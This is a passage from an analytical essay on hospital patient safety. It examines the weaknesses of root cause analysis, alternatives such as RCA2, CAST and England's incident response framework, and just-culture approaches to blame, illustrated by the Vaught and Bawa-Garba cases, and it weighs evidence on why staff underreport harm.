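Wu and colleagues' main complaint was that hospitals used root cause analysis to ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it, but rarely checked whether the risk had fallen. The three authors found no peer-reviewed study of whether the method reduced risk. In their example, a nurse connected a pain-relief infusion to a vein instead of the space around the patient's spinal cord. The hospital's team saw that the catheter's design made this mistake easy, but decided the design was beyond its scope and recommended retraining. An American reporting system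 had received 1,600 reports of the same misconnection since 1999.

A defender can fairly answer that serious incidents are too rare in one hospital for anyone to detect a modest benefit. Studies of morbidity and mortality conferences have the same problem. There is some weak evidence of improvement. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations* (2023), a review of 11 studies, describes one in which local managers rated the effect of 277 completed actions. They judged that 84% had made things better or much better and that none had made things worse. I expect managers would rate their own changes favorably even if patients had not benefited.

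Critics also object to the method's name. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* that it implies a single cause, or a small number of them. They add that common techniques make this worse, because a timeline or a single chain of "whys" favours a simple, linear story. Defenders mostly concede the point about the name. The National Patient Safety Foundation calls the term "problematic" and kept it only because hospitals were so used to it, and PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* mentions "systems analysis" as an alternative. A competent team looks for many causes, as ISMP Canada's did, but plenty of teams do not. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) uses the term "root cause seduction" for the habit of hunting for one cause or a handful.

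Peerally and colleagues also blame deadlines, which were 60 days in the UK and 45 in the United States. A team that has to deliver a report on time may come to see the report as the goal, and may stop at a cause that suits everybody. The argument for a deadline is that memories fade and the hazard remains in place while the team deliberates. The National Patient Safety Foundation kept the 45-day limit and lists a longer review as a warning sign that the process is failing. The fluorouracil analysis far exceeded that limit. The team first visited the centre three months after the overdose and finished its report six months after that. It makes more sense to fix the obvious hazard at once, as the centre did with its label, and give the investigators the time they need.

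Independent investigation is harder to arrange. Hospital staff usually investigate their own colleagues, and *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) describes a case that shows the danger. At the end of a kidney transplant, an anaesthesiologist gave 30,000 units of a blood thinner instead of 3,000, and the patient lost the new kidney. The surgeon, who was influential, complained to senior managers about "incompetence". The head of anaesthesiology dismissed the anaesthesiologist, the analysis dealt only with that person, and the hospital changed nothing else. Insiders understand the work better than outsiders, and the National Patient Safety Foundation recommends interviewing the people involved but keeping them off the team. That would not have stopped this surgeon, who was never on the team. Peerally and colleagues wanted professional investigators instead.

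Even a good analysis may help only the hospital that conducted it. ISMP Canada found seven similar fluorouracil overdoses, all fatal, but information about them was so hard to find that the centre's staff had little chance of learning from them. Wu and colleagues pointed out that more than 6,000 American hospitals used pain-relief pumps like the one in their example, and that changing the device would work better than teaching every hospital's staff to cope with it. The VA's national centre partly addresses this problem because it can pool reports, send out alerts and negotiate with suppliers, but as of 2008 it issued only a handful of alerts a year. Publishing an analysis does not always prevent similar errors either. *Another Possible Good Use of a Checklist* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2015) notes that eight years after the fluorouracil report, ISMP Canada described another patient who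 received the drug too fast, this time over two days instead of seven.

### Counting weak remedies

The best-documented criticism is that hospitals choose weak remedies. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviews all 302 analyses that a large teaching hospital in New York State conducted between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 of them proposed any solutions. The most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders of an existing policy (15.2%). The abstract gives the total number of solutions as 731 and the results section gives 499, but only 499 fits the reported average of 4.7 per analysis.

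One of those analyses followed an operation in which the surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The reviewers wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", attributed the event partly to human error, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings.

Hibbert and colleagues (2018) found much the same across the public hospitals of Victoria, Australia. They graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses on the VA's scale and rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. Of the analyses, 72% contained no strong recommendation.

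These counts assume that a remedy's place in the hierarchy predicts how well it will work. Peerally and Dixon-Woods warn that nobody has properly evaluated the hierarchy in health care. Remedies classed as strong can also still depend on someone's judgement. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025) lists as strong a recommendation to alter an electronic form so that only a senior enough doctor can authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call. This is certainly better than a poster, but a tired doctor can still authorise the wrong change.

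Kellogg and colleagues also argued that the same kinds of event kept happening. Surgeons continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years, despite an analysis each time. The analyses therefore did not eliminate the problem, but they may have reduced it. The hospital performed 35,000 operations a year, and nobody knows how many objects its surgeons would have left behind without the analyses.

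Peerally and colleagues give an example of weak remedies followed by a repeat event. A surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation after an assistant had brought a second lens into the room. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, trained its staff and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient there received the wrong lens, this time one the surgeon had selected.

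Not everyone gave up on the method. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a reply to the papers by Kellogg's and Peerally's teams, insisted that "the RCA is not dead". The critics' evidence is consistent with that view. It is strong evidence against the way hospitals choose remedies and follow them up, but much weaker evidence against asking why an accident happened.

### RCA2

The National Patient Safety Foundation had already tried to fix root cause analysis in 2015. It added an "A" for action and called the result RCA2, pronounced "RCA squared".

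Under RCA2, a hospital decides which events to investigate by scoring how bad each one could plausibly have been and how often similar events are likely to happen. Most hospitals had waited for serious harm before investigating. In one worked example, a patient slides off a shower chair and hits his face, but X-rays show no fracture. The harm is minor, but a similar fall could kill someone, so the event gets the highest score and a full review. Near misses qualify for review in the same way, and the foundation estimates that they are 10 to 300 times as common as the harmful events they resemble.

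A team of four to six people should start within 72 hours. The chief executive, or another senior manager, approves or rejects each action they propose and explains any rejection. One named person, never a committee, must carry out each approved action by a set date. Somebody then measures the result. For instance, a hospital that introduces a new way to get staff to clean their hands might watch 100 encounters with patients over a week and expect staff to comply in 95% of them. It might also look for a 20% fall in the infections that staff pass on.

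This comes close to answering Wu and colleagues' question about whether the risk has fallen, but RCA2 requires only one measure for each action, and a record that somebody carried out the action is enough. A hospital could follow the guidance and still not know whether its patients were safer.

### An accident with nothing out of the ordinary

RCA2 also keeps the term "root cause", and the fluorouracil overdose is a good test of it. Almost everything about that afternoon was normal. The dose was standard for the patient's cancer, the label followed the pharmacy's reading of the law and professional guidelines, and the pump worked as designed. Nurses in the unit were used to leaving one task to check another, and a rate of 28.8 millilitres an hour was not unusual there.

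The nurse's arithmetic error cannot by itself explain the death, although it is the obvious candidate for a root cause. Arithmetic errors are part of normal work, and a pharmacist also made one while reviewing the same patient's order. The pharmacist's error did no harm because a technician noticed that the pharmacist's figure for the volume of drug did not match the computer's.

The other candidates for root cause are no better. The patient would probably have lived if the label had been clearer, the doctor's order had included a rate, or the pump had limited the flow, so each omission could be called the root cause. But the same omissions were present on other days when nobody died. ISMP Canada concluded that no single action or condition was the cause and that the combination killed her. Which one gets called the "root" mostly depends on where the investigators stopped, or what they thought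 they could change. "Contributing factor" is a more accurate term, meaning a condition that made the incident more likely without being its only cause.

### CAST

The pharmacist's error was harmless because the technician had a second figure to compare it with, whereas the nurse had only a misleading label. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a method of accident analysis called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) that concentrates on such differences. Its users ask why the controls that should have prevented an accident failed. Peerally and Dixon-Woods explain that, in the theory behind CAST, the parts of a system keep one another within limits through constraints and feedback, and accidents come from inadequate control. A system can be dangerous even when every part is working as designed.

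Analysts begin with the hazard and the limit that the system should have enforced. For the overdose, the limit is that no pump may deliver fluorouracil faster than a patient can survive. They then map everyone and everything with some control over that limit, from the pump and the nurses up to the pharmacy, the managers and the manufacturer. They ask what each was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its behaviour made sense at the time. Finally, they look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication between its levels.

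In the cancer centre, the pharmacists controlled the label but had not helped evaluate the pump. Doctors and pharmacists probably did not know how complicated the nurses' calculations were. Staff thought the centre's systems were safe because they knew of few or no serious incidents, but the centre had no well-developed way of reporting near misses and gave staff little feedback on the incidents they did report. The people who could have fixed the problem therefore had no regular way to learn about it. A better label would fix only this one problem. ISMP Canada also recommended a standing group in which front-line staff could raise such problems, and a CAST analysis would focus mostly on that kind of remedy.

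ISMP Canada found all of this with an ordinary root cause analysis, so a skilled team can manage without CAST. CAST's advantage is that a weaker team, having drawn the whole structure, would find it harder to end its analysis with the nurse. But CAST also takes more time and expertise, which hospital teams lack, and no one has yet shown that it makes patients safer than a good root cause analysis does.

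### England's framework

England's National Health Service (NHS) decided to investigate less often and more thoroughly. Its earlier policy set thresholds for serious incidents and recommended root cause analysis for them. According to *How were patient safety incidents responded to*, the policy was meant to reduce the "industry" of incident reporting and encourage learning, but criticism of the industry continued. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, published in August 2022, replaced the policy. Each NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals or other services, now writes its own plan for which incidents to investigate in depth and which to handle with a shorter review. Investigators look at how the whole system worked instead of searching for a root cause.

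This should leave more time for the investigations that matter most, but it gives trusts more freedom to avoid awkward ones. Patient Safety Learning reviewed trusts' plans and recommended a national standard for judging them and a central place to keep them. It also suggested that the NHS consider independent reviews.

Staff seem to like the change. HSSIB, England's national safety investigator, reports in *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift under patient safety incident investigation* (2025) that they are positive about what the framework can do for patients, but that trusts need more money and support to apply it consistently. The full report, *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, draws partly on feedback from hundreds of people who attended HSSIB's own training courses, and they may be keener on the framework than most.

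The NHS has also been piloting the framework in general practice (family medicine). Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) is a formative evaluation of the second year, which helps organisers improve a programme while it is running. Finding out whether fewer patients come to harm requires a different kind of study, and Patient Safety Learning has called for a full evaluation.

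## Just culture and the limits of blame

England's framework directs investigators towards the whole system, but a review will occasionally find someone who came to work drunk or stole a patient's painkillers. Hospitals need a way to tell such a person from the nurse who forgot to divide by 24, and before staff report a mistake, they want to know how managers will judge them. A rule that makes this distinction is usually called just culture, and it reserves sanctions for reckless or malicious conduct, not honest mistakes.

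The standard definition of just culture comes from Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*. He described an atmosphere of trust in which an organisation encourages people to provide safety information, and even rewards them for it, but they also know "where the line must be drawn between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour". He thought a "no-blame" culture was neither feasible nor desirable, because a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage, deserve severe sanctions. He also expected that workers would not respect an employer who forgave everything.

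Just culture also differs from leniency. A lenient manager finds a nurse at fault but reduces the penalty. Under just culture, a nurse who makes an honest mistake deserves no penalty, while a nurse who takes a reckless risk faces discipline even if the patient is unharmed.

### The substitution test

Reason's best-known way of deciding whether someone deserves blame is the substitution test, which he credits to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person involved with someone in the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience. If the replacement probably would not have behaved differently, given how events looked at the time, blame is inappropriate and will only obscure faults in the system. Reason also suggested asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made a similar error.

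In the fluorouracil case, something close to this test happened by accident. A second nurse worked out the pump rate and agreed with the first nurse's wrong answer.

The test is one step in a decision tree that Reason meant investigators to apply separately to each unsafe act. They first ask whether the person intended harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a safety procedure. If the person broke a procedure that was unavailable, unworkable, unintelligible or wrong, the system induced the violation. If the procedure was sound, the violation may have been reckless. The substitution test is for people who did not knowingly break a procedure. Someone who fails it may have been negligent, unless inexperience or poor training explains the error. Someone who passes is blameless, though a person with a history of unsafe acts may need training or counselling.

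Hindsight bias can make the test too harsh, because colleagues who know that the patient died may be too confident that they would have noticed the danger. The test can also be too generous. If half the doctors on a ward skip washing their hands, a comparable colleague might well have skipped it too.

### Marx's three categories

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, paid more attention to shared bad habits. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Patient Safety And The "Just Culture"*, his first guide for hospital executives, written in 2001, used four concepts: human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. He later settled on three categories. The definitions and responses below follow ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*.

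| Category | Definition | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended failure in perceiving, thinking or acting | A nurse transposes the digits of a dose | Console the person and redesign the system |
| At-risk behaviour | A choice by someone who does not see the risk, or wrongly believes it is insignificant or justified | A nurse skips an identity check because she knows the patient | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
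| Reckless behaviour | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A surgeon operates while drunk | Take disciplinary action, up to dismissal |

The difficult distinction is between at-risk and reckless behaviour. ECRI bases it on whether the person recognised the risk, and knowingly breaking a rule is not enough to make someone reckless. Staff often break rules to get around a missing medicine or a faulty scanner, and colleagues admire the nurse who handles six new admissions in a shift. Shortcuts that save time every day and almost never hurt anyone soon stop feeling dangerous. Coaching is a conversation about the risk and the person's reasons for taking it. It ideally happens before anything goes wrong, and it does not go on the person's disciplinary record.

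The response should not depend on the outcome. In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx complained that hospitals tend to ignore a dangerous choice when the patient is unharmed, but go after whoever touched the patient last when the patient is hurt.

Marx said in the same interview that the local culture decides what counts as reckless. Everybody would condemn a doctor who did not scrub before an operation, but a doctor on a ward round may clean their hands only half the time without anyone objecting. A hospital can declare that skipping a safety check is reckless, but staff will soon find out whether it enforces that standard. Relying on local culture is realistic, but it also allows a hospital's existing prejudices to influence the judgement. When Marx's firm asked hospital staff about the same hand-hygiene lapse by a nurse and by a doctor, they had "radically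 different views" of what accountability should look like.

### Leape, Wachter and Dekker

Lucian Leape, the physician who defended the Institute of Medicine's estimate of deaths from medical error, was a leading advocate of no-blame systems thinking. He held that nearly all errors come from conscientious people working in badly designed systems, and that punishing them mainly teaches them to hide mistakes. This view assumes that very few people deserve blame, so it offers little guidance on where to draw the line between honest error and blameworthy conduct. In practice, employers, licensing boards and courts decide.

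Robert Wachter, who interviewed Marx for PSNet, came to think this left out too much. In 2009 he and Peter Pronovost, another leader of the safety movement, published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on balancing "no blame" with accountability. Wachter told MDedge that "no blame" was right for "innocent slips and mistakes", which make up most errors, but that failing to follow reasonable safety standards was blameworthy. Their main example was hand hygiene. Hospital compliance was rarely better than 30% to 70%, according to The Hospitalist. AHRQ PSNet's *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* notes that most of the penalties they suggested for repeated failures involved suspending a clinician's right to treat patients at the hospital.

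Hand hygiene is a good example for Wachter and Pronovost because a doctor who has been taught the rule, has a sink nearby and has had several reminders is not making a slip when he or she fails to wash. Marx would probably begin by coaching that doctor. But he also warned that some violations of policy are the right thing to do, and a rule that half the staff ignore may be unworkable. Under Wachter and Pronovost's approach, the people who write and enforce the rules decide which violations deserve blame. According to PSNet's summary, enforcement tends to be lax, particularly when physicians are involved.

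Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, rejects grading culpability at all. *Restorative Just Culture*, a paper he co-wrote with Kaur, de Boer and others, calls the versions of Reason, Marx, and Wachter and Pronovost "retributive", because each assesses how bad an act was and sets a consequence to match. The paper argues that this makes staff less willing to bring bad news and leaves open who decides what is acceptable. It adds that a person's place in the hierarchy affects what looks just, which fits what Marx's firm found about doctors and nurses.

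Dekker would ask who is hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet that need. After a drug error, the patient's family may need an honest explanation and an apology, while the nurse may need counselling and help returning to work. Patients, families, staff and managers work out the answers together. People are still accountable, but accountability here means telling others what happened and helping to repair the damage. The evidence about patients is limited. Most people may find it validating to tell their story in a restorative process, but *Humanizing harm*, which supports the approach, calls the evidence for this "tentative".

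Dekker gives the decision to everyone affected, which is fairer than leaving it to one manager. But a group conversation may not settle whether a nurse is safe to work the next shift, and someone has to decide when a case is too serious for conversation. NHS England's *Being fair tool* combines his approach with Reason's. Its users consider Dekker's three questions and then apply the substitution test. They refer cases to the police if they suspect that a crime contributed to a death or life-changing harm. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team must use the tool together, and they may use it only if a systems-based review has raised concerns about an individual.

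### RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to give a sedative to Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient awaiting a scan. Vaught typed the first two letters of Versed, the sedative's brand name, into an electronic drug cabinet and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles used for breathing. She injected it and left, and Murphey died. Vaught reported the error at once. The hospital fired her, and she later lost her nursing licence and faced criminal charges.

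There was plenty of evidence against both Vaught and the hospital. The Nation reports that Vaught overrode at least five warnings and admitted to being complacent and distracted. She also failed to notice the warning on the vial, or to realise her mistake when the drug turned out to be a powder that needed mixing. *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), by ISMP, the American counterpart of ISMP Canada, gives the case against the hospital. The cabinet released a paralysing drug after a two-letter search, and the radiology unit had no barcode scanners. Nurses overrode the cabinet every day, and had used overrides to obtain almost two dozen of Murphey's medicines in the preceding days. ISMP had already received reports of the same mix-up elsewhere.

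On 25 March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation, according to *What’s changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught’s conviction?* in Becker's Hospital Review.

A systems thinker in Leape's tradition would say the best response was to change the cabinet and the packaging. By 2020 at least one manufacturer let hospitals require five letters for an override search, and Vaught's hospital had also made changes. These measures protect patients from the same error by any nurse, while the prosecution removed only Vaught.

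Reviewers who applied Marx's categories reached conflicting conclusions. ISMP concluded that managers should have consoled Vaught for choosing the wrong drug and coached her about her at-risk choices. ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse* classed her behaviour as at-risk, reckless or possibly both, and argued that no staffing problem could excuse failing to read the label. The substitution test is not much easier to apply. Most of her colleagues would have overridden the cabinet, but it is much less certain that most would also have missed the label. This is why Reason wanted investigators to judge each act separately.

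Wachter and Pronovost might well call reading the label a reasonable safety standard. But the penalties they proposed were mostly suspensions for people who repeatedly broke established rules, and a criminal conviction for a single fatal error goes far beyond that. Asking Dekker's questions would have meant involving Murphey's family. Instead, the hospital reached a settlement in January 2018 that barred them from speaking publicly about the error, which is almost the opposite of a restorative conversation.

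ISMP's main legal argument was that Vaught was not reckless because she never saw the risk. The jury may have agreed, since it convicted her of negligent homicide instead of the original charge, reckless homicide. Reason explains that negligence means failing to foresee and avoid what a reasonable and prudent person would have, and that it requires no proof of the person's state of mind. ISMP's argument therefore does not refute the homicide verdict. The underlying disagreement is over whether failing to notice a risk should ever be a crime, and a hospital's just culture policy cannot settle that because it does not bind prosecutors.

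The verdict frightened many nurses. Several told Fortune (2022) that colleagues would be much less likely to report their own errors. For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one American hospital in the months after the verdict. Nearly all of them pointed out that Vaught had followed the reporting rules and suffered anyway. Some had stopped accepting spoken orders from doctors, even when waiting for a written one delayed treatment.

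With only eight volunteers, the interviews cannot show how common these reactions were, and they recorded what nurses feared, not how many errors they reported. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, notes that nurses already worried about taking personal blame for faults in the system. Dekeseredy and colleagues report that after a nurse in Washington State killed herself in 2011 following a fatal drug error, half the nurses in a state survey thought their employers would hold an error against them. They also report that in 2024 Kentucky became the first state to protect health workers from criminal prosecution for unintentional errors.

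### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, aged six, died at Leicester Royal Infirmary in England on 18 February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, had treated him and failed to recognise his sepsis. The hospital's computer system had broken down that day, which delayed test results, and the consultant in charge was away for part of the day.

In November 2015 a jury found Bawa-Garba guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence, and she received a two-year suspended prison sentence. In June 2017 a tribunal suspended her from practice for a year but refused to strike her off the medical register. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court struck her off. In August 2018 the Court of Appeal overturned that decision and restored the suspension. The sanction changed twice in 14 months, although the tribunal and both courts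 were judging the same conduct.

The case is awkward for all three positions. A systems thinker can point to the computers and the absent consultant, but other doctors have worked in similar conditions without missing sepsis. Wachter and Pronovost's approach is of little use because the main failure was in clinical judgement, and Bawa-Garba had not repeatedly ignored a safety rule. A restorative process would have given Jack's parents a central role, but his mother said publicly that she wanted Bawa-Garba struck off. Dekker's method has no obvious answer when the people who are hurt say they need a sanction.

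Much of the alarm among doctors concerned their written reflections, the notes they keep on their own mistakes to learn from them. Many believed that the prosecution had used Bawa-Garba's notes against her. According to *70% of GPs say writing reflective notes is unsafe following Bawa-Garba* (2018), by the law firm Capsticks, it had not, although notes made by her appraiser formed part of his witness statement. In the poll of 400 general practitioners that Capsticks describes, 58% had changed how they recorded their reflections. A British Medical Association survey of 8,000 doctors found that only a quarter were happy to record reflections, according to Pulse.

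A more careful study, *Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case* (Medisauskaite, Potts and colleagues, 2021), found less damage. The researchers happened to be surveying doctors in England about professional behaviour while the case went through the courts. They compared 474 doctors who answered before the High Court struck Dr Bawa-Garba off, between the two rulings, or after the Court of Appeal's decision. Confidence that the GMC's disciplinary procedures were fair fell by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, then recovered by about half that amount. Doctors' intentions to reflect on their practice and to raise concerns did not change measurably.

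These doctors were not responding to a poll about the controversy, so they had less reason to exaggerate its effect. But different doctors answered in each period, only 71 answered after the final ruling, and the researchers could not calculate a response rate. The results are compatible with the polls, because a doctor can intend to reflect and still write something blander. In *I feel many of my reflections are forced*, a later study of foreign-trained doctors training as general practitioners in Britain, one trainee wrote that after the case "it appears certain reflections should be edited".

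### Staff surveys and Mersey Care

Staff surveys are the most common way to check whether a hospital has a just culture. In national surveys, American hospital staff have long given some of their least favourable answers to questions about punishment for errors. Hutchinson summarises a survey of staff at one hospital before and after it introduced a restorative approach. The share who trusted the hospital to handle events fairly rose from 25.3% to 40.3%, and the share who feared disciplinary action fell from 34.9% to 27.3%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but other changes at the hospital could explain some of it, and most staff still did not express trust.

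Surveys taken at a single point in time are even weaker evidence. *Effects of Just Culture and Empowerment on Patient Safety Activities* links just culture to safer habits among hospital nurses, but careful nurses may also be more inclined to think well of their managers.

The best-known restorative programme is at Mersey Care, an NHS trust with about 8,000 staff that provides mental health and community services around Liverpool. Before the programme, half of its clinical staff said they felt inhibited about speaking out after adverse events. The trust often suspended people while it investigated them. It meant suspension to be neutral, but staff experienced it as punishment. From 2016 it suspended people only when there was evidence of a threat, replaced many investigations with conversations among everyone involved, and removed judgemental language from its policies. Volunteers promoted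 the approach across its sites.

Kaur and colleagues examined the results after 18 months. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units fell from 66 to 37. Requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378, which the researchers took as a sign that staff felt freer to ask for help. Reports of adverse events rose by 7% to 18% a year. The researchers put the total financial benefit at about £2.5 million, or 1% of the trust's costs.

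Suspensions did fall, but this mostly measures whether managers followed the new policy. The growth in reports is harder to credit to the programme because the researchers counted it from 2014, two years before the programme began. They also assumed that the true number of incidents had stayed about the same. The financial estimate is the weakest result. The researchers simply assumed that the programme caused half of the savings they found. Most of those savings came from the pay bill. After corrections for inflation and acquisitions, it fell from £157 million to £143 million in one year and rose to £154 million the next.

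The study also had no comparison trust, and its interviews were mostly with executives and managers. Its authors included Dekker and two Mersey Care executives, although the paper says the researchers had no part in running the programme. Later figures look even better, but they come from a Northumbria University page advertising a course it runs with the trust. The university reports that disciplinary investigations fell by 85% and suspensions by 95% while the workforce more than doubled. Neither the university nor Kaur and colleagues report whether fewer patients came to harm.

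## Why failures go unreported

Staff at Mersey Care reported more adverse events each year, and Kaur and colleagues assumed that the true number had stayed about the same. If they were right, staff had been leaving many events unreported. Underreporting is the gap between the failures that happen and those that people report. Reports alone can't show how large that gap is, so researchers look for failures another way, usually by reading patients' charts, and check how many of them staff had also reported.

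### Chart review against voluntary reports

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods of finding adverse events, using the same 795 patients treated at three large American hospitals in October 2004. The first was the hospitals' voluntary reporting. The second was a set of indicators computed from the codes on each patient's discharge record. The third, the Global Trigger Tool, relies on trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, who search each chart for "triggers" such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. A trigger is only a clue, so the reviewers read further to see whether care had harmed the patient, and a doctor signs off the result.

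| Method | Adverse events found | Fatal events found |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 4 |
| Discharge codes | 35 | 4 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 393 | 8 |

Staff had reported 1% of the events, at hospitals that had invested heavily in safety. All the researchers had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool and paid for part of the study, but the definition of harm is a bigger reason for caution. It covered any unintended injury from care that needed extra monitoring or treatment, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. A rash from a correctly prescribed antibiotic could count, and few nurses would file an incident report about one. The 1% figure therefore exaggerates how often staff keep quiet about mistakes. But the low rate is hard to attribute only to minor harms, because staff had reported none of the eight fatal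 events.

The US health department's inspector general did a similar exercise on a national sample for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012). Doctors had found harm in the charts of 780 patients on Medicare, the government insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, and the auditors asked the hospitals which of these events their reporting systems had captured. The hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them (14%), including only two of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because two years had passed since the patients left hospital and some hospitals may have lost reports or held them back.

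The follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, came out in July 2025 and covered patients who left hospital in October 2018. The share of harm events that hospitals missed had fallen from 86% to 49%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had definitely captured 94 of the 266 events, or 35%, and the auditors could not tell whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%.

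The improvement is also hard to attribute to staff reporting. The 2012 figure was for incident reporting systems, while the later one includes "other surveillance systems". Hospitals found most of the 94 events by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time. They seem to have become better at looking for harm, but it is much less clear whether nurses and doctors now report more of it.

### The argument from blame

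Leape held that punishment teaches people to hide their mistakes. If so, the obvious remedy is to stop blaming them and wait for reports, but this works only if four things are true.

1. Staff recognise most failures when they happen.
2. When staff recognise a failure and say nothing, the main reason is fear of blame.
3. The hospital is able to remove that fear.
4. Once the fear has gone, staff have enough reason to spend time on a report.

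The inspector general's surveys strongly suggest that staff do not recognise most failures. In 2012 the auditors asked hospital administrators to explain each missing report. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought that staff had not seen anything reportable. Often no error was visible, the harm was an expected side effect, or the event was so frequent that people had grown used to it. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Unlike a fall, which happens at a particular moment, an infection develops over days, and the nurse who notices the fever may not be the one who put in the catheter.

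Hospitals gave similar answers in the follow-up. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and another 20% were difficult to distinguish from the patient's disease. Confusion persisted even when reporting was required. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) identified 15 captured events that federal or state rules required hospitals to report, of which they reported five. One hospital did not report an infection because its staff believed the patient had it on arrival, although it developed more than three days after admission.

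Fear is more likely to play a part when staff do recognise a failure. In 2012 the administrators classed a quarter of all events as ones that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. The administrators suspected that staff had been too busy or had assumed that a colleague would file the report. Direct observation makes the lack of time plausible. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who study how organisations learn, followed 26 nurses in hospitals with a reputation for good nursing. Each nurse ran into a problem about once an hour, usually a missing supply or piece of information. In 93% of cases the nurse found a quick way round the problem and told nobody who might have prevented it from happening again.

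Rob Bethune, a British trainee surgeon who worked on improving hospital care, admitted not reporting incidents in his own practice. His excuses were that it was too hard, that "the forms take ages" and that nothing would happen as a result. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) calls the last of these futility, the belief that speaking up is safe but pointless, and argues that the 2025 findings point to futility more than fear. Staff had some reason to believe this. Of the 40 events they reported in the 2012 sample, 28 led to an investigation and five to a change of policy.

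These explanations probably understate fear. The auditors got them by asking hospitals, and a manager is unlikely to tell a federal auditor that the nurses are frightened. Fear can also affect what people recognise as a failure, since a surgeon who fears an inquiry has a motive to call a bleed a known complication. And no hospital can promise its staff that they will never face a prosecution like RaDonda Vaught's.

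Reducing blame should therefore lead staff to report more of the failures they recognise. It will do little when nobody connects an infection with a catheter, or when a nurse has six other patients and never heard what became of her last report.

### Edmondson's eight units

The best-known evidence that blame suppresses reports is Edmondson's 1996 study of eight units at two teaching hospitals, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises. She had set out to show that units with better leadership and teamwork make fewer drug errors. For six months, medical investigators working independently of her counted errors by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Meanwhile, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered questions about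 their unit and its nurse manager.

Units whose managers were rated better at coaching had higher error rates. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The link became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for severity of illness, so it does not seem to arise because sicker patients need more drugs and perhaps get the best teams.

She concluded that the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors, not that they necessarily made more of them. The strongest support comes from separating the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from staff's own reports and 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts. With only eight units, the second figure could easily be due to chance. If good managers had caused more errors, the two correlations should have been about the same.

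A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, watched and interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. With one exception, this ranking closely matched the error rates. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and a nurse there who had made an error said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

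The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. The open units may also have been safer, but her data cannot show that. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report was not significantly correlated with error rates, although the correlation was in the same direction. The study does show that a hospital would be foolish to reward the unit with the fewest reported errors, because that unit might be either the safest or the one where people are most afraid to report.

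### The arithmetic of reports

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = events × share of events that staff recognise × share of recognised events that staff report

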